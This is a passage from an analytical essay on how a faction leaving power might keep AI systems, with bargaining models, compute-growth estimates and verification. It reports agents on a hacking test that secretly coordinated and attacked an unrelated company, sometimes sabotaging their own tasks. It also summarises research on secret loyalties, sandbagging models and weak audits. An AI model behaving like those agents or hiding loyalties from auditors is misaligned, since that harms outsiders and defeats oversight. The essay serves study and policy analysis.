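The proposal offers less protection when the faction has the model weights, because it can try to train the refusal out of its copy. Changing the conscience of an army would take much longer. Law-following design therefore protects a successor mainly when the successor controls the systems, or when someone independent of both sides controls their training. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect a healthy demand for henchmen unless the law discourages them, and an outgoing faction planning to return would be an obvious buyer.

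### An owner who is not in control

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a reason to doubt that machines will do what their owner wants, as the argument has assumed so far. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that had nothing to do with their assigned tasks.

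The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined anyway. Some ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would help the group, and one assigned work to many of the others. Within a few days, they had organised themselves on a scale that human plotters would find difficult. At least one agent refused to join. A LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, includes what appears to be a passage from the report saying that this agent judged the activity malicious.

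The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, read them with the help of AI agents that were often unreliable, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information. But OpenAI agrees that its agents carried out the attack. OpenAI says it identified the agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

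AISI later had a similar problem. It was comparing two simulated networks, in 122 test runs of seven models, when some agents took what it calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI's job includes finding dangerous behaviour before it can do harm, so an outgoing faction with less expertise would probably do no better.

The two incidents are weak evidence about how armed robots would behave, because neither involved weapons and the Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test. But they show that having the weights and the computers is not enough to control what agents do.

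This makes the faction less powerful, because it could not be confident that its machines would keep a plan secret, start on the right day or stop when told. If they followed the plan only 70 per cent of the time, and the attempt otherwise failed, the faction's chance of success would fall from 0.8 to 0.56 and its coup value from 43 to about 29, which might deter a cautious faction from trying.

The same unreliability is bad for everyone else. A successor can discourage a deliberate coup by leaving the faction enough money or threatening to punish it, but neither would prevent an attack that nobody ordered. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a serious one each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be

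1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

however generous the successor had been. Even a successful coup might not leave the faction in charge. Forethought warns that AI systems which only pretended to share a coup leader's aims could help him take power and then take it from him.

It would also be hard to tell an accident from a breach of the bargain. When Pinochet put his soldiers on alert in 1990, ministers knew who had given the order. If the electricity grid failed and investigators traced the attack to the faction's data centre, the faction might truthfully say that it had ordered nothing, but a guilty faction would say the same. The successor might then seize the data centre to be safe, and start a war with people who had kept the bargain.

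## Whether reserved power fades or grows after the handover

Chile's elected presidents could wait for Pinochet to grow old, and the commanders who followed him were less willing to take risks for his privileges. A faction that keeps AI systems, by contrast, might be stronger ten years after the handover than on the day it left power. This is a second reason reserved AI control could be more dangerous than command autonomy, besides its weaker need for soldiers' consent. But the danger depends heavily on what the faction kept, because some AI assets lose value much faster than an army does.

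### Slow decline and sudden decline

In their model of the handover, Fearon and Francois assume that the military's chance of a successful coup never rises after it leaves office. Over time, the new government can reform the army and promote commanders with weaker ties to the old regime, and ordinary people may come to regard a return to dictatorship as unacceptable. Fearon and Francois acknowledge that the army could temporarily grow stronger if an elected government became unpopular, but they leave that case to later research.

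A slow decline in the military's power suits both sides. The military enjoys its share of the income for years, and the government gradually takes control as the threat of a coup fades. A sudden decline that everyone can foresee is dangerous because the military has little to lose by attempting a coup while it still can.

Myanmar's army put up with the first kind of decline in December 2018, when it let the department that ran local administration pass, at least formally, to civilian control. The signs of decline were stronger after the 2020 election. Desertions had increased, and the NLD had won Kengtung, an eastern township where many voters were serving soldiers. Aung San Suu Kyi's economic advisers were also planning second-term reforms that would weaken the army's businesses. Fearon and Francois point out that a government could sometimes avert a coup at such a moment with a one-off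 payment. Last-minute talks apparently took place in Myanmar, but either she offered too little or the generals did not believe her.

A faction whose power comes from an off switch could face the same kind of deadline. Suppose it can shut down the treasury's only fraud-detection system. It loses that threat on the day a replacement is ready, and if the successor announces the date, the faction knows how long it has left to use the switch. If the successor moved the work to the replacement gradually, the faction would have less reason to act on any particular day.

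### The earlier bargain when the threat grows

The faction in the earlier example left power with direct control of an income stream worth 65. Ruling was worth 60 to it, and a coup had a 0.5 chance of success and cost 15, so attempting one had an expected value of only 15. Suppose automation raises the chance of success, the value of ruling, or both, while the cost stays the same.

| Chance of success | Value of ruling | Value of attempting a coup | Does the faction keep to the deal? |
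|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 15 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 60 | 39 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 120 | 45 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 120 | 93 | No |

In the second row, raising the chance of success to 0.9 does not break the deal. Even certain success would not, because the faction would give up 65 to get 60 − 15 = 45. Better weapons are therefore not enough by themselves if governing is no more attractive than before. An attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success multiplied by the value of ruling is more than 80.

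Automation could raise the value of ruling even if the economy didn't grow. In Fearon and Francois's formula, if the weight on next period's income (δ) is 0.9 and the risk of revolution is 10 per cent per period, staying in power is worth about 4.7. If loyal machines cut that risk to 1 per cent, it is worth about 9.1, nearly twice as much. The same machines might also make power easier to seize.

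The deal can also break from the other side. The successor had a 0.6 chance of seizing the stream, at a cost of 40, and stood to lose 1 on average by trying. If its own AI systems raised that chance to 0.8, it would gain

0.8 × 65 − 40 = 12.

A stream that grows is also more tempting to seize. If its value doubled to 130 while the chance of success stayed at 0.6 and the cost of attacking at 40, the successor could expect to gain 38 by attacking. Growth protects the faction only if the difficulty of seizing the holding rises faster than its value.

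### Why a growing faction invites an attack

The successor may attack before the faction becomes dangerous. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can start a war even when both sides know each other's strength and would prefer a peaceful division. The side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later, so the other may choose to fight while it still has the advantage.

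Inspections might not prevent this. Powell describes how the British government was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It went to war as it grew more confident that it could not. A successor that suspected the faction of doubling its compute every year might likewise become more willing to attack once inspectors confirmed the suspicion.

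Powell also describes another way war can start, in which a state attacks because deterring the other side forever would cost too much. In the example, even small costs of this kind could make a seizure worthwhile. Suppose the successor has to spend 1 every year on guarding against the faction. If each year counts 0.9 times as much as the year before, this spending is worth 10 in total. A seizure with a 0.6 chance of success would save 6 of this on average, turning the expected loss of 1 into a gain of 5.

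The successor could try to buy peace by giving the faction more, but a payment in chips, or in money that buys them, would strengthen it for the next round. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models this problem with two states that divide territory again in every period. The territory a state holds today determines its chance of winning a war tomorrow. Let x be the share that the side making the demands already holds, p(x) its chance of winning with that share, and c the other side's cost of fighting. If the other side is neutral about risk, the division stops changing only where

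x = p(x) + (1 − δ)c.

The share a side holds has to equal its chance of winning a war, plus a little extra because the other side would rather avoid one. If a small gain in territory greatly improves those odds, the larger side gradually takes over the smaller one. If territory affects the odds less, the two sides settle into a rough balance.

If the faction holds compute instead of territory, whether its power fades or grows depends on how well compute translates into force. A successor with 90 per cent of the compute might slowly squeeze out a faction with 10 per cent. But if that 10 per cent gave the faction a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight, perhaps because it also had armed machines, it could demand more than a tenth, and the successor would do better to concede something than to fight. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

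In Fearon's account, two states avoid war as long as each side's odds of winning one change smoothly, because one state can always find a concession small enough for the other to accept. War becomes possible when the odds jump, as when a state gains land on the far side of a river. A new AI model that could break into the other side's weapons would cause such a jump, and it might arrive with little warning.

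In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a side that is growing stronger does not reassure the other by limiting its own future power, as states sometimes do with demilitarized zones. A faction could similarly offer to cap its compute, but it would have to let the successor verify the cap.

### An army's budget and a developer's revenue

An army on a fixed budget does not build up wealth that compounds. It spends most of its money on wages, food and fuel, and needs the same amount again the next year. Its tanks earn no income and eventually wear out. If the economy grows by 5 per cent a year and the military budget doesn't, the army's share of national income falls by nearly two-fifths in ten years.

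Armies that own businesses are a partial exception. Fearon and Francois report that companies connected to Myanmar's military first made fortunes from natural resources and government construction contracts, then moved into banking and transport. The army's wealth could therefore grow under an elected government, but that wealth did not make its soldiers more loyal or its officers better at planning a coup.

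An AI company can reinvest more directly in its own strength by selling access to a model, spending the money on compute, and using the compute to train a better model to sell. The model can also help with the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this could eventually speed up technological progress sharply, because human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year while the total mental work AI can do has been growing more than 500 times as fast. The argument extrapolates from trends measured by early 2025, and the faster growth would make little difference overall until AI's contribution to research became large.

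Small differences in growth matter a great deal over several years. Suppose a faction starts with 10 per cent of a country's compute and doubles it every year, while everyone else's grows by 50 per cent. The faction's compute, relative to the rest, rises by a third each year. It starts at one-ninth of the rest, so it reaches parity after t years, where

(2 / 1.5)^t = 9,

which gives t ≈ 7.6. If both grow at the same rate, however fast, the faction stays at 10 per cent.

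| Faction's compute each year | Everyone else's each year | Faction's share after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Grows 1.5 times | 32% |
| Doubles | Doubles | 10% |
| Doubles | Grows 2.5 times | 3.5% |
| Quadruples | Grows 2.5 times | 54% |
| Does not grow | Grows 2.5 times | 0.1% |

### How fast compute is growing

The lower rows are closer to the 2026 market. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. This estimate covers only new capacity, but total capacity would eventually grow at about the same rate if the trend lasted. A faction that only doubled its compute every year would then have a shrinking share of the total.

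Some developers have grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers. If a faction started with a tenth of all compute and quadrupled its share of the hardware every year while everyone else's compute grew 2.5 times a year, it would have more than everyone else combined in less than five years.

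This would be hard to sustain, because a developer's compute can grow faster than the total supply only while the developer uses a small part of that supply. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, but that the whole buildout would have to accelerate for their scaling to continue. Spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so accelerating it further would require dramatic economic changes.

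OpenAI also shows that counting the compute a company uses as its own can be misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An outgoing faction that rented its compute could grow very fast while its providers cooperated, but it could lose all of its compute when they stopped. If the faction owned a data centre instead, a successor would have to send police to take it.

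Revenue does not yet seem to pay for all of this growth either. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on track to spend more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their operations brought in as cash. OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's record stock market listing raised little more than the company owed within a year under its existing contracts. A faction that investors and lenders avoided would probably have to grow more slowly than these companies did.

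The research part of the loop is harder for outsiders to judge, partly because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study. Even if AI did all the research, the developer would still need chips and the money to buy them, so the faction's growth would keep depending on people outside it.

### Whether faster growth favours a small faction

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that a small faction could fall further behind if AI made growth itself speed up. If everyone follows the same accelerating path, and each economy's growth rate depends on its size, the largest grows fastest and its lead widens.

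Suppose that the successor starts with 90 units of economic output, the faction starts with 10, and each has a percentage growth rate proportional to its size. By the time the successor has doubled to 180, the faction has reached only 10.6, and its share of total output has fallen from 10 per cent to 5.6 per cent. This assumes that the two economies are separate. A faction that can trade with everyone else shares in the growth of the whole economy, which gives the successor a reason to threaten to cut it off.

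The faction is better off if the other 90 units belong to many rival companies that do not cooperate. The faction might then be the largest single bloc, even with 10 per cent. It might also be ahead in technology and grow faster than its size would suggest. Forethought thinks that one company outgrowing the whole world is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on leading AI, and then have to use it to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before competitors caught up.

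The figures Forethought gives for this are demanding. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that had acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before it lost its lead would need to double its holding every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

Forethought estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, though faster growth is more plausible according to a later note on the essay. At one doubling a year, the company would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else grew. But a faction inside one country does not need to outgrow the world to threaten a government with a small army, so it would need to grow much less than these figures suggest.

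Rivals can also copy what the leader discovers, which Forethought considers the strongest objection to its own argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model on training methods that American companies had developed, and competitors can train their models on a leading model's answers. The faction needs to sell access to its model to pay for more compute, but every sale gives rivals a chance to learn from the model.

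A company may keep secrets more easily than a country, because it can refuse sales that would help its competitors. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the important secrets. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. A faction that lives under the successor's police and buys its electricity from the successor's grid would find it hard to meet those conditions. The claim about leaks also depends on the AI systems themselves keeping secrets, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face give some reason to doubt that they would.

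Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how leading AI companies could turn market power into political power. They might, for instance, pressure a country by denying it software it could not do without, much as workers use a national strike. But he says this particular danger depends on how easily and cheaply competitors can catch up with the best models.

### What happens to a frozen copy

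Competitors currently seem to catch up quickly with the leading AI models. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) say that leading models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear, and that Chinese companies and developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are only a few months behind. This is an opinion article about whether AI companies are good investments, and it does not measure the gap. But if it is roughly right, an outgoing faction that kept the best model and never improved it could lose its advantage within months of the handover.

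The faction could improve the copy a little without training a new model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that better prompting, tools and similar additions improved models each year about as much as tripling their training compute would. Combined with bigger training runs and better algorithms, these additions improved the best models as much as a more than 30-fold yearly increase in training compute would. A faction that relied on the additions alone would fall behind by a factor of about ten each year, measured in equivalent training compute. The estimate dates from 2025, and a tenfold gap in training compute does not make a model ten times worse at any particular job.

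A frozen copy keeps its skills, but other people acquire the same ones. According to Epoch AI, the cost of achieving a given level of performance with a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. At the lower rate, work that cost $175 million to run one year would cost about $19 million the next. The faction could no longer charge much for that work, and the successor could afford the same capability for its own defence.

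The obsolescence of the faction's AI model is less reassuring when the successor is slow to use the newer systems it can afford. A model that can find a weakness in a ministry's software this year can still find it next year if nobody has fixed it. The faction's copy might lose nearly all its commercial value and still threaten old computers in a provincial tax office.

The spread of open models would reduce the value of the weights the faction had kept, but if it had also kept some compute, it could replace them with a newer model for free. The successor should therefore not assume that a faction with a data centre will be limited to the model it had when it left.

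### Old chips and new ones

A data centre's share of the world's AI compute also shrinks quickly if nobody expands it. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* explains that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's AI compute even if chips never wore out. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, chips older than two years would provide only about 16 per cent of the total. A faction that began with 10 per cent of the compute and bought nothing more would have about 4 per cent after one year and less than 1 per cent after three.

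The market has moved on from particular chips just as fast. Nvidia's H100 led the surge in capacity in 2023. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, by January 2026 the H100 accounted for less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue and the newer B300 accounted for most of it.

These figures probably exaggerate how quickly the faction would lose the ability to do harm. A thousand old servers can still run as many copies of the old model as before, and perhaps more copies of a newer, more efficient one. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6 times, because running agents depends on more than raw computing power. A faction with older chips might therefore fall behind even faster in running agents than in computing power. But a few thousand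 copies might be enough for blackmail or sabotage, even if they were a tiny fraction of what the successor could run.

Owned chips can also earn money while they are useful. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents some of its data centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. A faction with its own data centre could do the same, even if its model had no customers left, and spend the rent on replacement chips. It would still have to buy them from suppliers that the successor might be able to pressure.

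### The holding most likely to grow

A copy of the weights in a safe normally loses value each month, and a fixed set of servers loses it more slowly. Both need little from the faction, though, so they can survive years of neglect. A working developer that owns its data centres, keeps its engineers and has paying customers is more likely to grow. It can replace an outdated model, rent out spare capacity, and borrow against future income. It also has good commercial reasons to expand, so a successor could not treat each new building as evidence of a plot.

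Forethought gives three conditions under which a leading AI project would become most powerful relative to everyone else: AI improves very quickly, the improvement lasts, and the project can achieve it without relying on outsiders. Today's companies seem furthest from meeting the third, because they depend on rented data centres, bought chips and borrowed money. A faction that had already secured years of supplies or taken over a chip manufacturer would be closer to meeting it.

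Growth on this scale might take longer than one government lasts. In the first row of the compute table, the faction's share rises from 10 per cent to 21 per cent in three years and 32 per cent in five. Aylwin governed Chile for only four years. A president in his position could reasonably decide to leave confronting the faction to the next president, who would then face a faction with more than twice the share it had at the handover.

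## Undeclared copies and hidden loyalties

A president deciding whether to confront a faction needs to know what it still controls. An army is fairly easy to check, because soldiers draw pay and tanks stand in depots where inspectors can count them. Inspectors can also count data centres and chips, at least in part. But if a faction deletes its model weights in front of them, they still don't know whether it has kept other copies, and any system it hands over may secretly serve it. The president may therefore be unable to tell what the faction has given up. This is a third reason reserved AI control could be more dangerous than command autonomy.

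### Finding data centres and chips

Most research on checking such claims concerns treaties that would limit AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into watching known data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips that nobody declared. They think existing proposals could handle the first two. Inspectors can install cameras in a data centre, measure its power use and network traffic, and shut it down if they are still unsure. New chips are easier to track than most goods because few companies can make the most advanced ones.

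Undeclared chips are the weak point, and the difficulty depends on how many there are in one place.

| Size of site, in H100 equivalents | Power use | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or very large chillers on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

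Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that looked for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are also poor at revealing small sites, since millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the container. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 chips or even 100,000, although the larger would be hard to conceal.

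Sales records are more useful for finding out who owns AI chips than where the chips are. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI, which was looking only for large sites, had found the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the chips.

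A successor government has some advantages over a foreign inspector. It can read the electricity company's records, search buildings with a warrant and reward employees who report a hidden site. It has fewer if the faction is an army. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) advises against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because this could make verification much harder. A general could turn inspectors away by saying they would see secret weapons.

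The container matters more than its size suggests, because its hundred H100s could run about 600 copies of a model. That assumes about twelve servers and the earlier invented figure of 50 copies per server.

### Why a copy leaves no gap in the accounts

Inspectors can also check what a developer says about its training runs. If the developer has saved the model at regular intervals, inspectors can take one saved version, repeat the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and see whether they get the next saved version. They can also compare the computing the developer declares with the total its chips could have done. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 24 million chip-hours available in 100 days. If the declared work accounts for 15 million, the developer has to explain the other 9 million. The chips may have been idle, or they may have trained a model that nobody declared.

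Copying the weights uses almost no computing power and leaves the original intact, so it creates no such gap. Access logs might show a copy leaving the building, but only if the faction could not edit them and had not already made a copy before the logging began.

Suppose a successor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the faction has hidden something, and searches but finds nothing. How much this should reassure the successor depends on how likely the search was to find something if it was there. The figures in the second column are invented.

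| What the faction may have hidden | Chance the search would find it | Chance it is still hidden after the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A large data centre | 90% | 4% |
| A container of servers | 20% | 26% |
| A copy of the weights on a drive | 1% | 30% |

In the bottom row, the successor learns almost nothing from the search, so its view of the faction's honesty will depend on what it believed beforehand.

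### How inspectors tested South Africa's declaration

South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. By September 1991 it had removed the enriched uranium from them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it did not reveal the programme until March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had to judge whether the government had told them everything. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how they did this.

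Their most important test relied on the fact that enrichment does not create uranium-235, the form of uranium a bomb needs. It only concentrates what is already there. The amount that went into the enrichment plant therefore had to match the amount that came out:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the products and waste + losses.

At first the two sides did not match for the pilot plant, which had made the bomb material. A shortfall could have meant a hidden stock. The inspectors went through thousands of operating records, including those from shutdowns, and reports on unusual chemical losses. This narrowed the gap enough that ordinary errors in old records could explain it. Their estimate of how much the plant could have produced was also consistent with the declaration.

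The inspectors also audited transfers of uranium between the state corporation that enriched it and the arms company that built the weapons. They compared the identification numbers on surviving parts with records of the weapons' construction and dismantling. South Africa let them visit every site they asked to see, including some it had not listed.

Even so, the evidence was incomplete. Officials had finished destroying documents about the programme the day before the president announced it. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into experimental devices, or how workers had taken apart the first, demonstration device. The team could say only that it had found no sign of anything missing. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was accounted for. Kelley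 was the team's weapons engineer, and his first lesson for future inspectors is that nobody should destroy evidence before they have analysed it.

A successor could check chips, electricity bills and chip-hours the same way, by looking for conflicting records. But it has no equivalent of the uranium balance for model weights, which are more like the weapon designs. South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programme, which ended without international verification, shows the difficulty. When police arrested its former head, Wouter Basson, in 1997, they found trunks of programme documents that were supposed to have been destroyed.

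### Systems that still serve their old holder

A faction could also surrender everything it has and still benefit if a system it hands over has a secret loyalty to it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the term only for loyalties that somebody deliberately gave a model. The model may act on the loyalty only in rare circumstances, or look for opportunities in everything it does. A tax office might run such a system for years without noticing that it never selects the faction's companies for an audit. The faction would not need the weights or any compute, because its successor would supply both.

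Successors have a similar problem with people. Hadi could not have known in 2012 which of Yemen's officers would stand aside when the Houthis reached the capital two years later. But officers differ, and one may warn the president, whereas a thousand copies of one model would share the same loyalty. On the other hand, auditors can test a model in thousands of staged situations and compare its responses, which they could hardly do with an officer.

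### What auditors have managed to find

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the hidden aim of getting high scores from the automatic system that rated its answers, even when this made the answers worse. For instance, it would add chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong. Four teams that did not know the aim had three days to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and search the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

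This suggests that access matters a great deal, but there were only four teams. The three winners had both kinds of access, so we can't say which helped more. The model was also not loyal to anyone.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave three small models a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. The loyalty showed in about 70 per cent of test conversations designed to bring it out. They audited the models only by talking to them. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, no attempt exposed the loyalty, even if the auditor knew the circumstances in which it appeared. When the auditor knew the politician, direct questions exposed it in 10 to 17 per cent of attempts.

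Lamerton and Roger regard this as low, but the figures count single attempts. Seventeen per cent is 5 out of 30, so a patient auditor who knew the name would probably have noticed something. That is encouraging for a successor, which already knows which beneficiary to look for. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes a similar point, that a loyalty to someone in particular gives defenders something specific to test for. Auditors can repeat a situation with different names. When Lamerton and Roger did this, knowing both the politician and the circumstances, one model gave loyal responses in 18 per cent of attempts for its own politician and 4 to 8 per cent for others. But in models trained on a larger share of innocent material, direct questions that named the politician worked in at most one attempt out of 30. The beneficiary might also be one the successor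 had not thought of, such as a bank friendly to the faction.

The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. An AI reviewer rated random samples of 100 conversations from the data. When an eighth of the data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations that the reviewer found most worrying did too. When the share was about 3 per cent, one of the three most worrying conversations promoted it. These numbers are small, but a single suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a reviewer might miss subtler data. An outgoing faction could also supply cleaned-up data, though inspectors who repeated part of the training might then find that this data did not produce the model.

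A model's written reasoning can also expose a hidden loyalty. In tests of models with planted biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors without access to the models' internals succeeded more often when a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. A loyalty that never appeared there would presumably be harder to find without that access.

Access to the weights is less useful if the auditor cannot understand what it finds. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties in world politics. An AI auditor investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about its hidden behaviour was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation and 58 per cent with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts. Tools that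 read or altered a model's internal activity raised the success rate from about 40 to 47 per cent on one of the easier groups of models, and made almost no difference on a harder one. The auditor often ignored or misread good evidence, but it was a small model from 2025, so human experts or newer models might do better.

### Models that hide what they can do

The faction might also hand over a model that works at full strength only for people who know a password. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think that auditors can detect deliberate damage to a model's abilities fairly easily by measuring its performance. But the AISI-led experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues 2025) suggests that detection can be much harder if someone has designed the model to deceive auditors.

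One team prepared five models. Two hid some of their abilities unless given a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that hid abilities and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two out of five right, which is still worse than guessing.

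But retraining was better at repairing the models than at identifying them. A single example of a correct answer restored the full performance of both models that had been hiding it. Retraining sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made it a poor way to tell them apart, but that would not matter to a successor that only wanted a working model. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-protected abilities may be easier to recover than ones a model conceals for its own reasons.

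It is less clear that a successor could remove a loyalty this way. The successor has to know where the model goes wrong before it can show the model the correct answer, and Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which hidden behaviours survived safety training. Still, a successor with the weights can try, and can test the result where the faction isn't watching. If it also has the training data, it can look for the source of anything odd. If the faction only lets it talk to the model, it is in the same position as the team that failed in 2025.

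### The danger of suspecting too much

Nobody is known to have deployed a model with a secret loyalty of this kind. The nearest public case is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said the behavior was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, the behavior was not a secret loyalty, because nobody had put it there on purpose.

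Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of the time lacked the intelligence and independence to scheme for a patron in many situations, but might soon have both. They wrote this before the July break-in at Hugging Face, where agents cooperated for days on something nobody had asked them to do. Serving a patron undetected for years would be harder than that. A loyalty that appears only in a few circumstances requires much less ability, as Lamerton and Roger's experiment with small models shows.

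An undeclared copy of the weights also does nothing until someone runs it, and newer models soon overtake it. A successor might therefore do better to watch for large concentrations of chips than to hunt for every copy. This would miss the container of chips, but a few hundred copies of an ageing model are more a problem for the police than a threat to the state, unless the state's own computers are badly out of date.

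Too much suspicion could do more harm. Suppose that 5 per cent of the systems that factions hand over have a secret loyalty, and that an audit flags 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the honest ones. The audit would flag 40 disloyal systems and 190 honest ones out of every 1,000. A successor that treated every flag as a breach of the bargain would be wrong about five times out of six. The real rates are unknown, but the team that examined three harmless models and accused all three did worse than the audit in this example.

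Evidence of innocence may not help the accused either. Kelley recounts that Iraq cooperated extensively with nuclear inspectors in 2003 and that they documented the absence of any nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. They had other reasons for the war, and Iraq had deceived inspectors for years before that, but the case shows that a clean inspection may count for little once the other side has made up its mind. An AI faction would be in a worse position, because even opening every building it owned would not prove that it had no other copies. If it expects the successor to accuse it regardless, it has less reason to delete any it has.

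## Terms that could limit reserved control

A successor that can't check what a faction has kept should want it to keep as little as possible. The faction will still want protection, and it will ask for control of AI systems if no other protection looks likely to last. Five terms might protect it without leaving it an independent force: paying it to give up control, setting an expiry date, capping its compute, sharing custody of the systems, and making sure the state has other suppliers. Outgoing rulers have often accepted money, and South Africa tried an expiry date. The last three terms have no precedent in an exit bargain, so how they would work can only be inferred.

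### Paying for control

The successor could offer more money or legal safety instead of the weights and compute. Such an offer would naturally include non-voting shares and immunity in return for disclosure. But the successor can later cut any payment it controls down to the faction's coup value.

Take again the faction that values staying in power at 60 and has a coup value of 15. Suppose the successor puts 45 in a foreign bank, which releases it once the faction has handed over its systems, and promises an income at home worth slightly more than 15. The faction can then count on

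45 + 15 = 60,

and it keeps no AI systems at all. The successor can't take back the 45, and the income at home is just enough to make a coup not worth attempting.

Handing over the systems would also weaken the faction. If its chance of a successful coup fell from 0.5 to 0.3, its coup value would drop to 3, and the successor could cut the income at home to match. The faction would foresee this and ask for 57 in advance. But the faction could use money abroad to pay for mercenaries or rented compute. If that spending raised its chance to 0.7 instead, the successor would have to keep paying 27 at home.

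The bank and its government have to enforce the advance payment, and they might freeze it if the successor pressures them. Nobody can provide legal safety in advance, so a faction that mainly fears prison may refuse any sum.

A poor successor might offer a share of future AI income instead. Fin Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) explains why such an offer is hard to secure. An escrow account can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet, and common-law courts generally won't enforce the transfer of income from a contract nobody has signed. A legislature could pass a special law, but a later legislature could repeal it.

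### South Africa's sunset clause

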